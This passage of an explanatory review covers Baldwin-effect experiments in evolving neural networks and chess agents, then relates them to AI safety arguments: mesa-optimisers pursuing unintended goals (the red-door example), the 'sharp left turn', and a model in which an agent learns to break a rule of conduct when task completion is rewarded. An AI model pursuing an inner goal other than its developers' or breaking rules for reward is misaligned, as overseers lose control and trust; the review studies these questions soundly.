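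Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli explained this order with a theory of linear networks that have a hidden layer. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the data into modes. Each mode links one distinction between items to the attributes that go with it, and its singular value $s$ measures how much of the data it accounts for. Broad distinctions have larger values because they involve more items and attributes. If $a$ is the strength with which the network has learned a mode, and the starting weights are small, then in suitable units of time

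$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

The factor $a$ appears because the signal passes through two layers of weights, and the change in each layer is proportional to the strength of the other. Learning is therefore very slow at first, then fast, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. If a broad mode with $s=3$ and a fine one with $s=1$ both start at 0.001, the network will have learned only 3% of the fine mode by the time it has learned 90% of the broad one (by calculation).

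Midler and Vazquez tracked the order in which networks came to distinguish categories by measuring how far apart the hidden units' responses to different categories were. Under both ordinary training and the plain genetic algorithm, the broad categories separated first. Under the Baldwinian method, categories at all levels separated at the same time over the generations, while the error at birth stayed flat or rose for 4,000 generations.

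They then took networks from every 250th generation and trained them until they reached a fixed standard. Networks with no evolution behind them needed 1,597 epochs, or passes through the data, on average. The number fell steadily with the number of generations and reached 148 after 4,000. The usual order was missing from this training too. (The saving was expensive. A single line of 4,000 ancestors, each trained for 100 epochs, uses 400,000 epochs to save about 1,450.)

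### Selection or larger weights

Larger weights alone could produce all of this. That is an inference from the theory of learning, since Midler and Vazquez don't report how large the weights were after evolution.

The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each mutation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer, 2026) estimates that after $g$ generations, mutation alone produces a spread of $\sqrt{g}$ times the size of one mutation. After 4,000 generations that is about 0.63, or 11 times the spread of the original weights if they were evenly distributed. The estimate assumes that every weight mutates in every generation and that selection doesn't keep the weights small.

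Large random weights in the first layer would give each item its own strong pattern of hidden activity, regardless of category. One of eLife's reviewers suggested that the evolved networks separate the items in just this way, and that training then amounts to little more than linear regression. The output weights can do nearly all the learning, and the equation becomes roughly

$$\frac{da}{dt} = k\,(s-a)$$

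where $k$ grows with the strength of the hidden activity. Every mode now covers 90% of its distance in a time of $2.3/k$, whatever its singular value.

| Starting weights | Time to learn 90% of the broad mode | Time to learn 90% of the fine mode |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.70 | 4.55 |
| Large and random, with $k=4$ | 0.58 | 0.58 |

So larger weights would speed up learning and remove its order. They would also make the untrained network's wrong answers larger, which would raise its error at birth.

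Selection may still have contributed. The first networks needed about 1,600 epochs but had only 100, so most were presumably still in the slow early stage when the program scored them. A network with slightly larger weights would have left that stage sooner and scored better. If selection favoured larger weights this way, that would be a Baldwin effect in the broad sense. But the networks would have inherited only a setting that any programmer can choose, with no information about plants or animals.

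Choosing parents at random would separate these possibilities, but the study has no such control. Running one would take almost no computation, because scores don't matter when parents are random and so the 4,000 generations of networks don't need to be trained. Adding one random number with a standard deviation of 0.63 to each starting weight has the same effect as 4,000 rounds of mutation. If such networks also learn the task in about 148 epochs, selection isn't responsible for the speed.

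The other eLife reviewer also asked how much selection contributed, but proposed a different control, in which one network repeatedly trains for a short time and receives some noise. That network would be closer to a Lamarckian lineage because it would keep what it had learned.

If the evolved networks did beat the randomly mutated ones, shuffling the evolved weights within each layer would test whether the advantage depends on their pattern, because shuffling keeps their sizes but destroys any pattern. Training the evolved networks on items with a different hierarchy would then show whether the pattern helps with one set of data or with learning in general.

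Unevolved networks varied by 159 epochs around their average, while the evolved figure of 148 has a standard deviation of zero. Presumably Midler and Vazquez trained one evolved network repeatedly from the same weights and got the same result each time. If so, their tiny p-value applies only to that network and doesn't show how reliably evolution produces others like it.

### Why the letter networks improved at birth

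Keesing and Stork's letter networks also had one fixed task and a final test, yet their performance at birth rose. The most likely reason is that their genotype could only choose which detectors started with stronger connections, so the weights could not grow. The networks also had only one layer of adjustable weights. To learn faster, a network had to start with its strong connections in more useful places, which also made it better at birth. Midler and Vazquez's networks could become easier to train through changes in their hidden layer while their outputs stayed wrong.

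The plain genetic algorithm found a good inborn answer for both tasks, so mutation was not too crude to find one. The amount of training probably matters more. With no training, the Baldwinian method is identical to the plain genetic algorithm, so skill at birth must disappear somewhere between 0 and 100 epochs per life. The reviewer who suggested the regression account asked for results with different amounts of training, citing Keesing and Stork's finding that the amount made a large difference.

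It also matters when the program scores the networks. Grimmer imagines young birds that must identify a series of predators, with a probability $\epsilon$ of dying at each failure. On average, the logarithm of a bird's fitness is then

$$\log F = \log c + N_F\log(1-\epsilon)$$

where $c$ is the expected number of offspring for a survivor and $N_F$ is the number of failures. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and three birds all end up identifying every predator. One fails 60 times first, another fails 10 times, and the third has the skill from birth. Their chances of surviving are 55%, 90% and 100%. A final test, like the one Midler and Vazquez used, would score all three the same.

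Counting failures toward fitness should therefore improve performance at birth, though perhaps not enough to eliminate failures. Cutting failures from 60 to 10 raises fitness by 65%, but cutting them from 10 to none raises it by only 11%.

Grimmer proposes evolving networks in this way as a neutral test between nativism, the view that much of what we know is inborn, and empiricism, the view that we acquire it through general learning from experience. Selection could put knowledge into the starting weights or improve the learning algorithm, depending on the fitness landscape. But the test isn't entirely neutral, because the experimenter chooses when to score the networks, and that choice is part of the landscape.

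### Chess agents that learn during a game

Resendez Prado (2026), in *Personality Requires Struggle*, reports three regimes of the Baldwin effect in chess-playing agents. Each agent has a fixed program that predicts human moves, together with eight small networks that adjust its preferences. Evolution sets the wiring and starting weights of the small networks. In the learning condition, their weights also change after every move:

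$$\Delta w = \eta\,a\,(r-b)$$

Here $a$ is the activity of the sending unit, $r$ is a reward, $b$ is a running baseline for the reward, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Resendez Prado calls this rule Hebbian, although it uses a reward and does not use the receiving unit's activity. A weight can move at most 0.3 from its inherited value, and offspring inherit none of the changes.

Ten evolutionary runs included learning and ten did not, each with 20 agents and 50 generations. The agents played against Maia2, a program that imitates human players, at a rating of 1100. Agreement with the predictor's top-ranked move made up 60% of fitness, and winning made up only 20%.

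| Result at generation 50 | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | 0.471 | 0.485 |
| Mean win rate (a draw counts as half) | 42% | 49% |
| Mean agreement | 40.4% | 41.8% |
| Range of agreement across runs | 31.7–54.1% | 33.9–48.0% |

Learning gave no significant advantage in fitness, but the learners were still improving faster at the end, so longer runs might give a different result. Resendez Prado puts more weight on diversity, because agreement varied 2.36 times as much between runs with learning as between runs without it. Two tests of that ratio gave p-values of 0.041 and 0.367. Its 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 6.35, which includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference.

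Resendez Prado also tested two agents that had evolved with learning. Each played 100 games with learning on and 100 with it off, against opponents of three strengths. Against the weakest opponent, learning raised the first agent's win rate from 25% to 41% and lowered the second's from 34% to 25%. Against the middle opponent, learning lowered the second agent's win rate from 25% to 4%. Most of the rewards during a game concerned agreement with the predictor, so an agent could learn what the rule rewarded and still lose more games.

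With learning off, the first agent's agreement was still 44%, compared with 22.5% for the predictor without any evolved networks. Resendez Prado calls this partial genetic assimilation. But the agents that evolved without learning averaged 41.8%, and they had no learned behaviour to assimilate. The 22.5% baseline is also doubtful, because it measures how often the bare predictor chooses the same move as Maia2. The study defines agreement as choosing the predictor's own top-ranked move, and the bare predictor would score 100% on that measure.

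To show assimilation, researchers would have to turn off learning in agents from successive generations and test whether their inborn play came to match their ancestors' learned play. Resendez Prado acknowledges that a full demonstration would require tracking this over hundreds of generations, and calls the results only "Baldwin-compatible".

The third regime appeared when the predictor and the opponent were versions of the same program. In three of these four experiments, the agents came to copy the predictor on every move within 13 generations. Learning was on in all four experiments, so its contribution can't be determined from them.

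### Dividing a network between evolution and learning

When a simulation has both evolution and learning, it is easy to see a Baldwin effect that may not be there. *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026) simulates a grid of up to 10,000 cells that reproduce and compete, each with its own network. The first layer processes what the cell senses, and the later layers choose an action. In one condition both parts evolve, in another the first layer evolves while the later layers learn from reward, and in the third both parts learn. Ge and Cheng ran each condition three times at each of two network sizes, with 50,000 generations per run.

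With the smaller network, the mixed condition had the highest average fitness during training, about 335,000. Cells that learned in both parts reached 299,000, and cells that only evolved reached 150,000. The gap between the two learning conditions is small, since single runs typically differed from their averages by about 50,000, so it is only weak evidence that evolution had prepared the first layer for learning in the other layers.

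Ge and Cheng decline to call this a Baldwin effect. They decided in advance which layers would learn, so selection could not change that choice. Offspring also inherit their parents' learned weights in two of the three later layers, averaged if there are two parents, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance. The third layer starts with random weights in every newborn, so no cell could be born with the complete skill.

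The program pools cells' experiences and applies the average change to every living cell of the same type. A cell can therefore improve because of what happened to other cells, so its advantage may not come from a better starting point at all.

After training, Ge and Cheng took one saved network from each run and had these networks compete with learning and mutation switched off. Small networks that had only evolved had been the weakest in training, but now won 11 of their 15 comparisons, the most of any condition. Large networks that had only evolved won 2. Only 4 of the 15 pairings of conditions had the same winner in all three sets of runs.

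The networks don't learn during these contests, so the contests can't show a Baldwin effect either. Ge and Cheng write that showing one would require varying which layers learn and when learning starts, and measuring how well the networks adapt by learning during the test.

### Which comparisons the studies made

| Comparison | What it tests | Midler and Vazquez | Resendez Prado | Ge and Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
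| Offspring inherit nothing learned | Whether any gain passes through selection alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same search without learning | Whether learning changes what evolves | Yes | Yes | Partly, since inheritance differs too |
| Performance at birth across generations | Whether a learned skill becomes inborn | Yes | Only in two evolved agents | No |
| Learning speed of evolved and unevolved networks | Whether evolution made learning easier | Yes, on the item task | No | No |
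| Parents chosen at random | Whether selection caused the change | No | No | No |

Even in a perfect comparison, a better score with learning than without would not show that the evolved starting points differ, because learning can raise scores without changing what evolves. Carse and Oreland came closest to showing such a difference, since the same training helped one of their populations of animats and harmed the other. Their test also partly controls for random mutation, because both populations had mutated for the same number of generations. An equivalent test in Midler and Vazquez's study would take networks from the plain genetic algorithm before they had mastered the item task and measure how quickly they learned the rest.

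## What the experiments say about comparing AI training with evolution

Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left the most descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as they can. Writers on AI safety often cite this as a warning that an AI trained to do well on one measure may pursue something else. Critics reply that the comparison is misleading because evolution and AI training change different things. The Baldwin-effect experiments can test parts of both positions, though only on a very small scale.

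### An optimiser that produces optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser. Programmers choose the base objective, but nobody chooses the network's own objective, which training keeps because it led to good scores.

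In one example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent still navigates well but goes to a red object instead of a door.

In their illustration, evolution is the base optimiser and human brains are mesa-optimisers. A person's decision not to have children shows that the two objectives differ. In a footnote, they call this an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

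Mesa-optimisation, in which training produces an optimiser that nobody asked for, is distinct from meta-optimisation, in which the outer system's task is to produce good optimisers. Most Baldwin-effect experiments are closer to meta-optimisation, because the programmers put a learner in every individual and left the outer loop to tune it. These experiments therefore can't show whether mesa-optimisation would arise in training. They are more useful for studying what an inner learner ends up pursuing once it exists.

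### Pope's objection

Some researchers predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly jump in many fields at once and the methods for keeping it aligned with human aims fail. One argument is that humans made a similar jump, when brains that had evolved slowly produced civilisation very quickly. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans made such a jump but denies that it is evidence about AI.

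He supposes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In other species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection makes one slight change to the mix of genes each generation. If human culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Pope argues that AI training doesn't waste learning the way evolution does. Gradient descent edits the network that people will use, and nobody deletes that network after each step. To repeat what happened with humans, a developer would have to build an obvious inner optimiser whose objective didn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer loop, and let it run without supervision.

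He also argues that any difference between what ancient and modern humans want doesn't show what a single trained system will do when its surroundings change. People today grew up in the modern environment rather than learning in the ancestral one and then moving to it, so ancient and modern humans are different "training runs" from much the same starting point.

### Replies and newer versions

Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since it discards any case whose mechanism we understand and that doesn't apply directly to AI. This objection seems fair against Pope's broadest claim, that forecasters of AI progress have no reason to mention evolution at all, but it doesn't answer the narrower point that a jump caused by wasted learning can only happen where learning is being wasted.

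In a reply to Mowshowitz, Pope rejects comparing programmers to evolution on the basis that they choose the learning algorithm. He argues that programmers choose an optimiser for very different reasons from those that shaped the brain.

Another reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls Pope's account of evolution misleading, particularly his claim that what animals learn is lost in every generation. Baldwin would probably have objected too, since he thought young animals learned by imitating their elders. A commenter on Pope's essay suspects that once an AI understands enough to direct its own learning, it will suddenly get far more out of the internet, a store of culture that early humans didn't have.

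We can learn little about speed from these experiments. Nolfi's animats took 5,000 actions in a lifetime, about 1/240,000 of Pope's figure for a human generation (calculated here). Wu and colleagues' simulated ecology is the closest to Pope's mechanism. Its populations became established about three times as fast with learned changes as with random ones. That gain is modest, but the creatures had very little to learn.

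Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the difference between the two processes and argue that it makes the danger worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that selection had to fit everything into about 750 megabytes of DNA. A complete guide to when lying is safe wouldn't fit, so some people evolved to really care about honesty, which was simpler to encode. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter and can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut less. They conclude that we shouldn't expect even training in an environment exactly like our ancestors' to produce human values.

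*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, complains that the book supports its central thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026), another reply to the book, argues that evolution produces a general design for an organism, while a training run produces one particular AI. On that view, evolution's failure to give people the goal of genetic fitness suggests only that we couldn't give an AI the goals we want just by choosing an architecture and a few training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

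*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a closer comparison to AI training than natural evolution, because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they reward. The essay acknowledges that breeders have to wait for useful variation, while gradient descent adjusts each weight directly. It also expresses doubt that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would be safe.

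### Three ways of building on earlier learning

Whether AI development resembles evolution depends on which part of it one looks at. The table sorts three common practices by what they keep.

| Practice | What carries over | What disappears | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing architectures and training recipes | The recipe | The weights of each test model | Baldwinian inheritance |
| Fine-tuning or merging trained models | Trained weights | Little, at least by design | Lamarckian inheritance |
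| Pretraining, then learning from a prompt | Weights set by gradient descent | What the model picked up in the conversation | Baldwinian in form, with gradient descent as the outer loop |

Testing different training recipes most resembles Chalmers's experiment, since a recipe, like his learning rule, contains no weights. But his outer loop used only each rule's score, whereas developers can examine what a model learned and change the data or the reward in response. They can also train a new model on text that an older one wrote, which passes on some of what the older model learned even if they delete its weights.

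AI training also differs from Baldwinian evolution in how much learning is kept. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance before the full run by using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 combined used as much computation as the final run. If he is right, the developers kept most of the learning, whereas offspring in a strictly Baldwinian lineage inherit none of what their parents learned.

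In fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on new data, so the new model inherits what the old one learned. Merging combines the weights of several trained models, much as Ge and Cheng's simulation averaged some of the learned weights of two parents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) relates Lamarckian algorithms to population-based training, in which a program trains many networks side by side and replaces weak ones with altered copies of strong ones.

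Population-based training is a good match for evolution, but ordinary fine-tuning has no population. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and starting point is zero when there is only one individual, so all the change comes from the term for what parents pass on. Selection acts only if the developer trains several versions and keeps the better ones.

A model that inherits learned behaviour can also lose it in later training. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an agent that chooses between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and keeps count of which choice its environment rewards. Suppose people reward obedience 100 times, and the agent then trains where only finishing the task is rewarded. If it chooses in proportion to the counts and started with no preference, it breaks the rule about 1% of the time at first, 20% after 25 rounds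 of the new training and 50% after 100 (calculated). Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they don't claim that deployed language models work this way.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares gradient descent to human evolution and learning from the prompt to human learning. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. The next conversation starts from those same weights, as a Baldwinian child starts from its parent's starting point. MAML is the earlier case closest to this arrangement because its outer loop also used gradients.

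The comparison is weakest in the information the outer loop receives. A Baldwinian search gets only a score from each lifetime. During pretraining, the program computes an error for each word the model predicts and uses these errors to adjust every weight, so facts from the text can go straight into the weights. Buckman himself mentions that large language models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby.

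Even so, evolution might become a better analogy for AI training than human learning if developers do more meta-learning, as Charlie Steiner suggested in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023).

### How much an outer loop can make inborn

*The evolution argument sucks* argues that genes can't specify an organism that will reliably want a highly abstract goal as an adult, whatever its environment. The experiments don't test anything so abstract, but they show that selection can produce inborn content even when learned weights are discarded. With a fixed task, selection sometimes built the complete answer into Hinton and Nowlan's individuals, and it made Keesing and Stork's letter networks perform better at birth.

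These genotypes had plenty of room for detail, though, and many listed every connection or starting weight. In that respect, they are closer to an AI model's weights than to a genome, which has to specify a brain indirectly. So we can't assume that results about assimilation in these networks apply to inborn human goals.

In Hoke's experiment, inborn answers took up far more space than a learning rule, and learning contributed more as the number of tasks grew. This supports the assumption that what selection builds depends on how much it can encode. Pope makes this assumption, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in a different way.

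However, a small genotype isn't enough to produce something general. When Chalmers selected his 35-bit rules on only one task, they were nearly useless on new ones. By the same reasoning, a small genome wouldn't by itself favour real honesty over a few crude tricks for looking honest. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim, as their argument requires, that our ancestors had to look honest in many different situations. The simulations contain no honesty or friendship, so they support the general form of this argument but don't test its application to human values.

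Nor does a fixed task guarantee an inborn skill, since Midler and Vazquez's networks came to learn theirs faster without getting better at birth.

### Whether inner goals follow the outer score

Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires only that selection for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. *The evolution argument sucks* also accepts this claim. Ackley and Littman's agents, which learned to raise an inherited rating, are a small example.

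But none of their inputs counted offspring, so some mismatch was inevitable. Batali and Grundy's worlds are a better test because agents sensed the state that determined their fitness, so an evaluation network could in principle have represented fitness itself. Where evaluation evolved successfully, the inner goal followed fitness quite closely, and the remaining errors were often useful.

This gives some support to *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, which argues that the analogy implies an AI will probably just do what developers selected it for, if they keep their selection criteria constant. Relying on that after the environment changes would be a mistake, because an error that helps in one environment may do harm in another.

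A wrong inner target can also persist while the learner improves by its own measure. Lo and Zhao show this mathematically for a lineage that chooses between two actions. If the environment rewards the first action with probability $p$ and the lineage chooses it with probability $f$, the growth it loses in each generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

$$R = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

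Suppose $p$ is 0.8 but a faulty evaluator leads the lineage to an $f$ of 0.5. The loss is about 0.19, so over the long run the lineage multiplies about 18% less per generation than it could (calculated). If agents generate and test more variants of themselves, they only reach the wrong target sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

Their main comparison leaves out the Baldwinian case, so it can't show how a population would adapt if selection could act on the evaluator while offspring still had to learn for themselves. The mechanism they call Darwinian evolution has fixed inherited behaviour and no learning, and the other two both pass on what individuals learned.

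Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system that keeps its skill after its environment changes but uses it for the wrong thing. Najarro and Risi tested their robots on an injury that selection had never used, and both kinds walked a much shorter distance. The robot with fixed weights resembles a trained system in a new environment, while the one with Hebbian rules builds its weights afresh in each life and so resembles Pope's new training run. But both robots lost ability, as the red-door agent would if it forgot how to get through a maze, so the test did not show the failure that Hubinger and colleagues worry about most.

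Carse and Oreland's animats come a little closer, since training them to predict made good foragers worse at foraging if their ancestors had never had that training. The inner loop worked against what selection had rewarded, but only because the experimenters had added the prediction task themselves.

Another objection to the comparison, from the essay on selective breeding, is that a genome has no concept of genetic fitness, while a current language model can define it on request. The essay adds that understanding what developers want doesn't guarantee wanting it too, but argues that good training can largely connect the two. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less hopeful, and remark that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. The experiments can't help settle this disagreement, because none of the evolved agents could understand a developer's intentions.

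### What a varied task distribution changes

Selection on many tasks produced general learning rules in Chalmers's experiments and starting weights that adapted quickly in Fernando and colleagues' sine-fitting networks. Pretraining text is far more varied than either set of tasks, so if the same pattern holds, gradient descent on that text should produce weights that are good at learning from a prompt.

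Such weights can also hold a great deal of fixed content. Chalmers's genotype was too small to store 20 separate answers, but a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can both store facts and learn from its prompt. Varied training is therefore a reason to expect a large model to be able to learn, but it gives little reason to think the model lacks inborn content.

When the environment varies which action it rewards, selection can also favor agents that randomize their choices. In Brennan and colleagues' model, all copies of an agent face the same situation, and only those that choose the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose finishing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time obedience is rewarded. The fastest-growing lineage finishes the task 80% of the time, even though each copy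 is then rewarded only 68% of the time, and a copy that always finished the task would be rewarded 80% of the time. In a situation where finishing the task is never rewarded, the fastest-growing lineage never does it.

So a lineage might learn to break a rule occasionally because its environment sometimes rewarded that, and its behaviour would still match what selection favoured. The exact figure of 80% depends on every copy facing the same reward and on unrewarded copies leaving no offspring. Developers who fine-tune a single model don't usually create those conditions.

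The type of outer loop may matter less than what it can change. Evolutionary search and MAML did about equally well on the sine-wave task, where both adjusted the starting weights. This is one small task that doesn't test goals, but the result is some evidence against the idea that selection and gradient descent must produce different learners just because they search differently.

### The distance to a language model

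The largest genotype size reported in these experiments was 61,440 numbers, for Najarro and Risi's walking robot. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available language model from 2024, has about 6.6 million times as many parameters. None of the experiments used a language model, and nobody knows whether the trade-off between storing answers and learning them works the same way in a model that much larger.

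Many of the results also come from very few runs, and Ackley and Littman's evidence for a shift from learned to inborn behaviour comes from a single population.

In most of the experiments, the designers supplied the learning signal. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about animals, whose reward systems evolved, but it matters less for claims about AI, where developers also supply the signal. The experiments with evolved rewards look most like the human case, so they are a worse guide to ordinary AI training.

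For language models, researchers can also test the disputed claims directly. *The evolution argument sucks* argues that even poor evidence about how trained AIs behave in new situations is now better than a broad analogy. In a version of the red-door test, researchers would train several models in settings where two goals earn the same reward, then put them in settings where the goals no longer coincide and record which one each model pursues. Training a fresh model in the new settings would also help distinguish Pope's two cases, a trained system that meets a new environment and a new system that learns there from the start.
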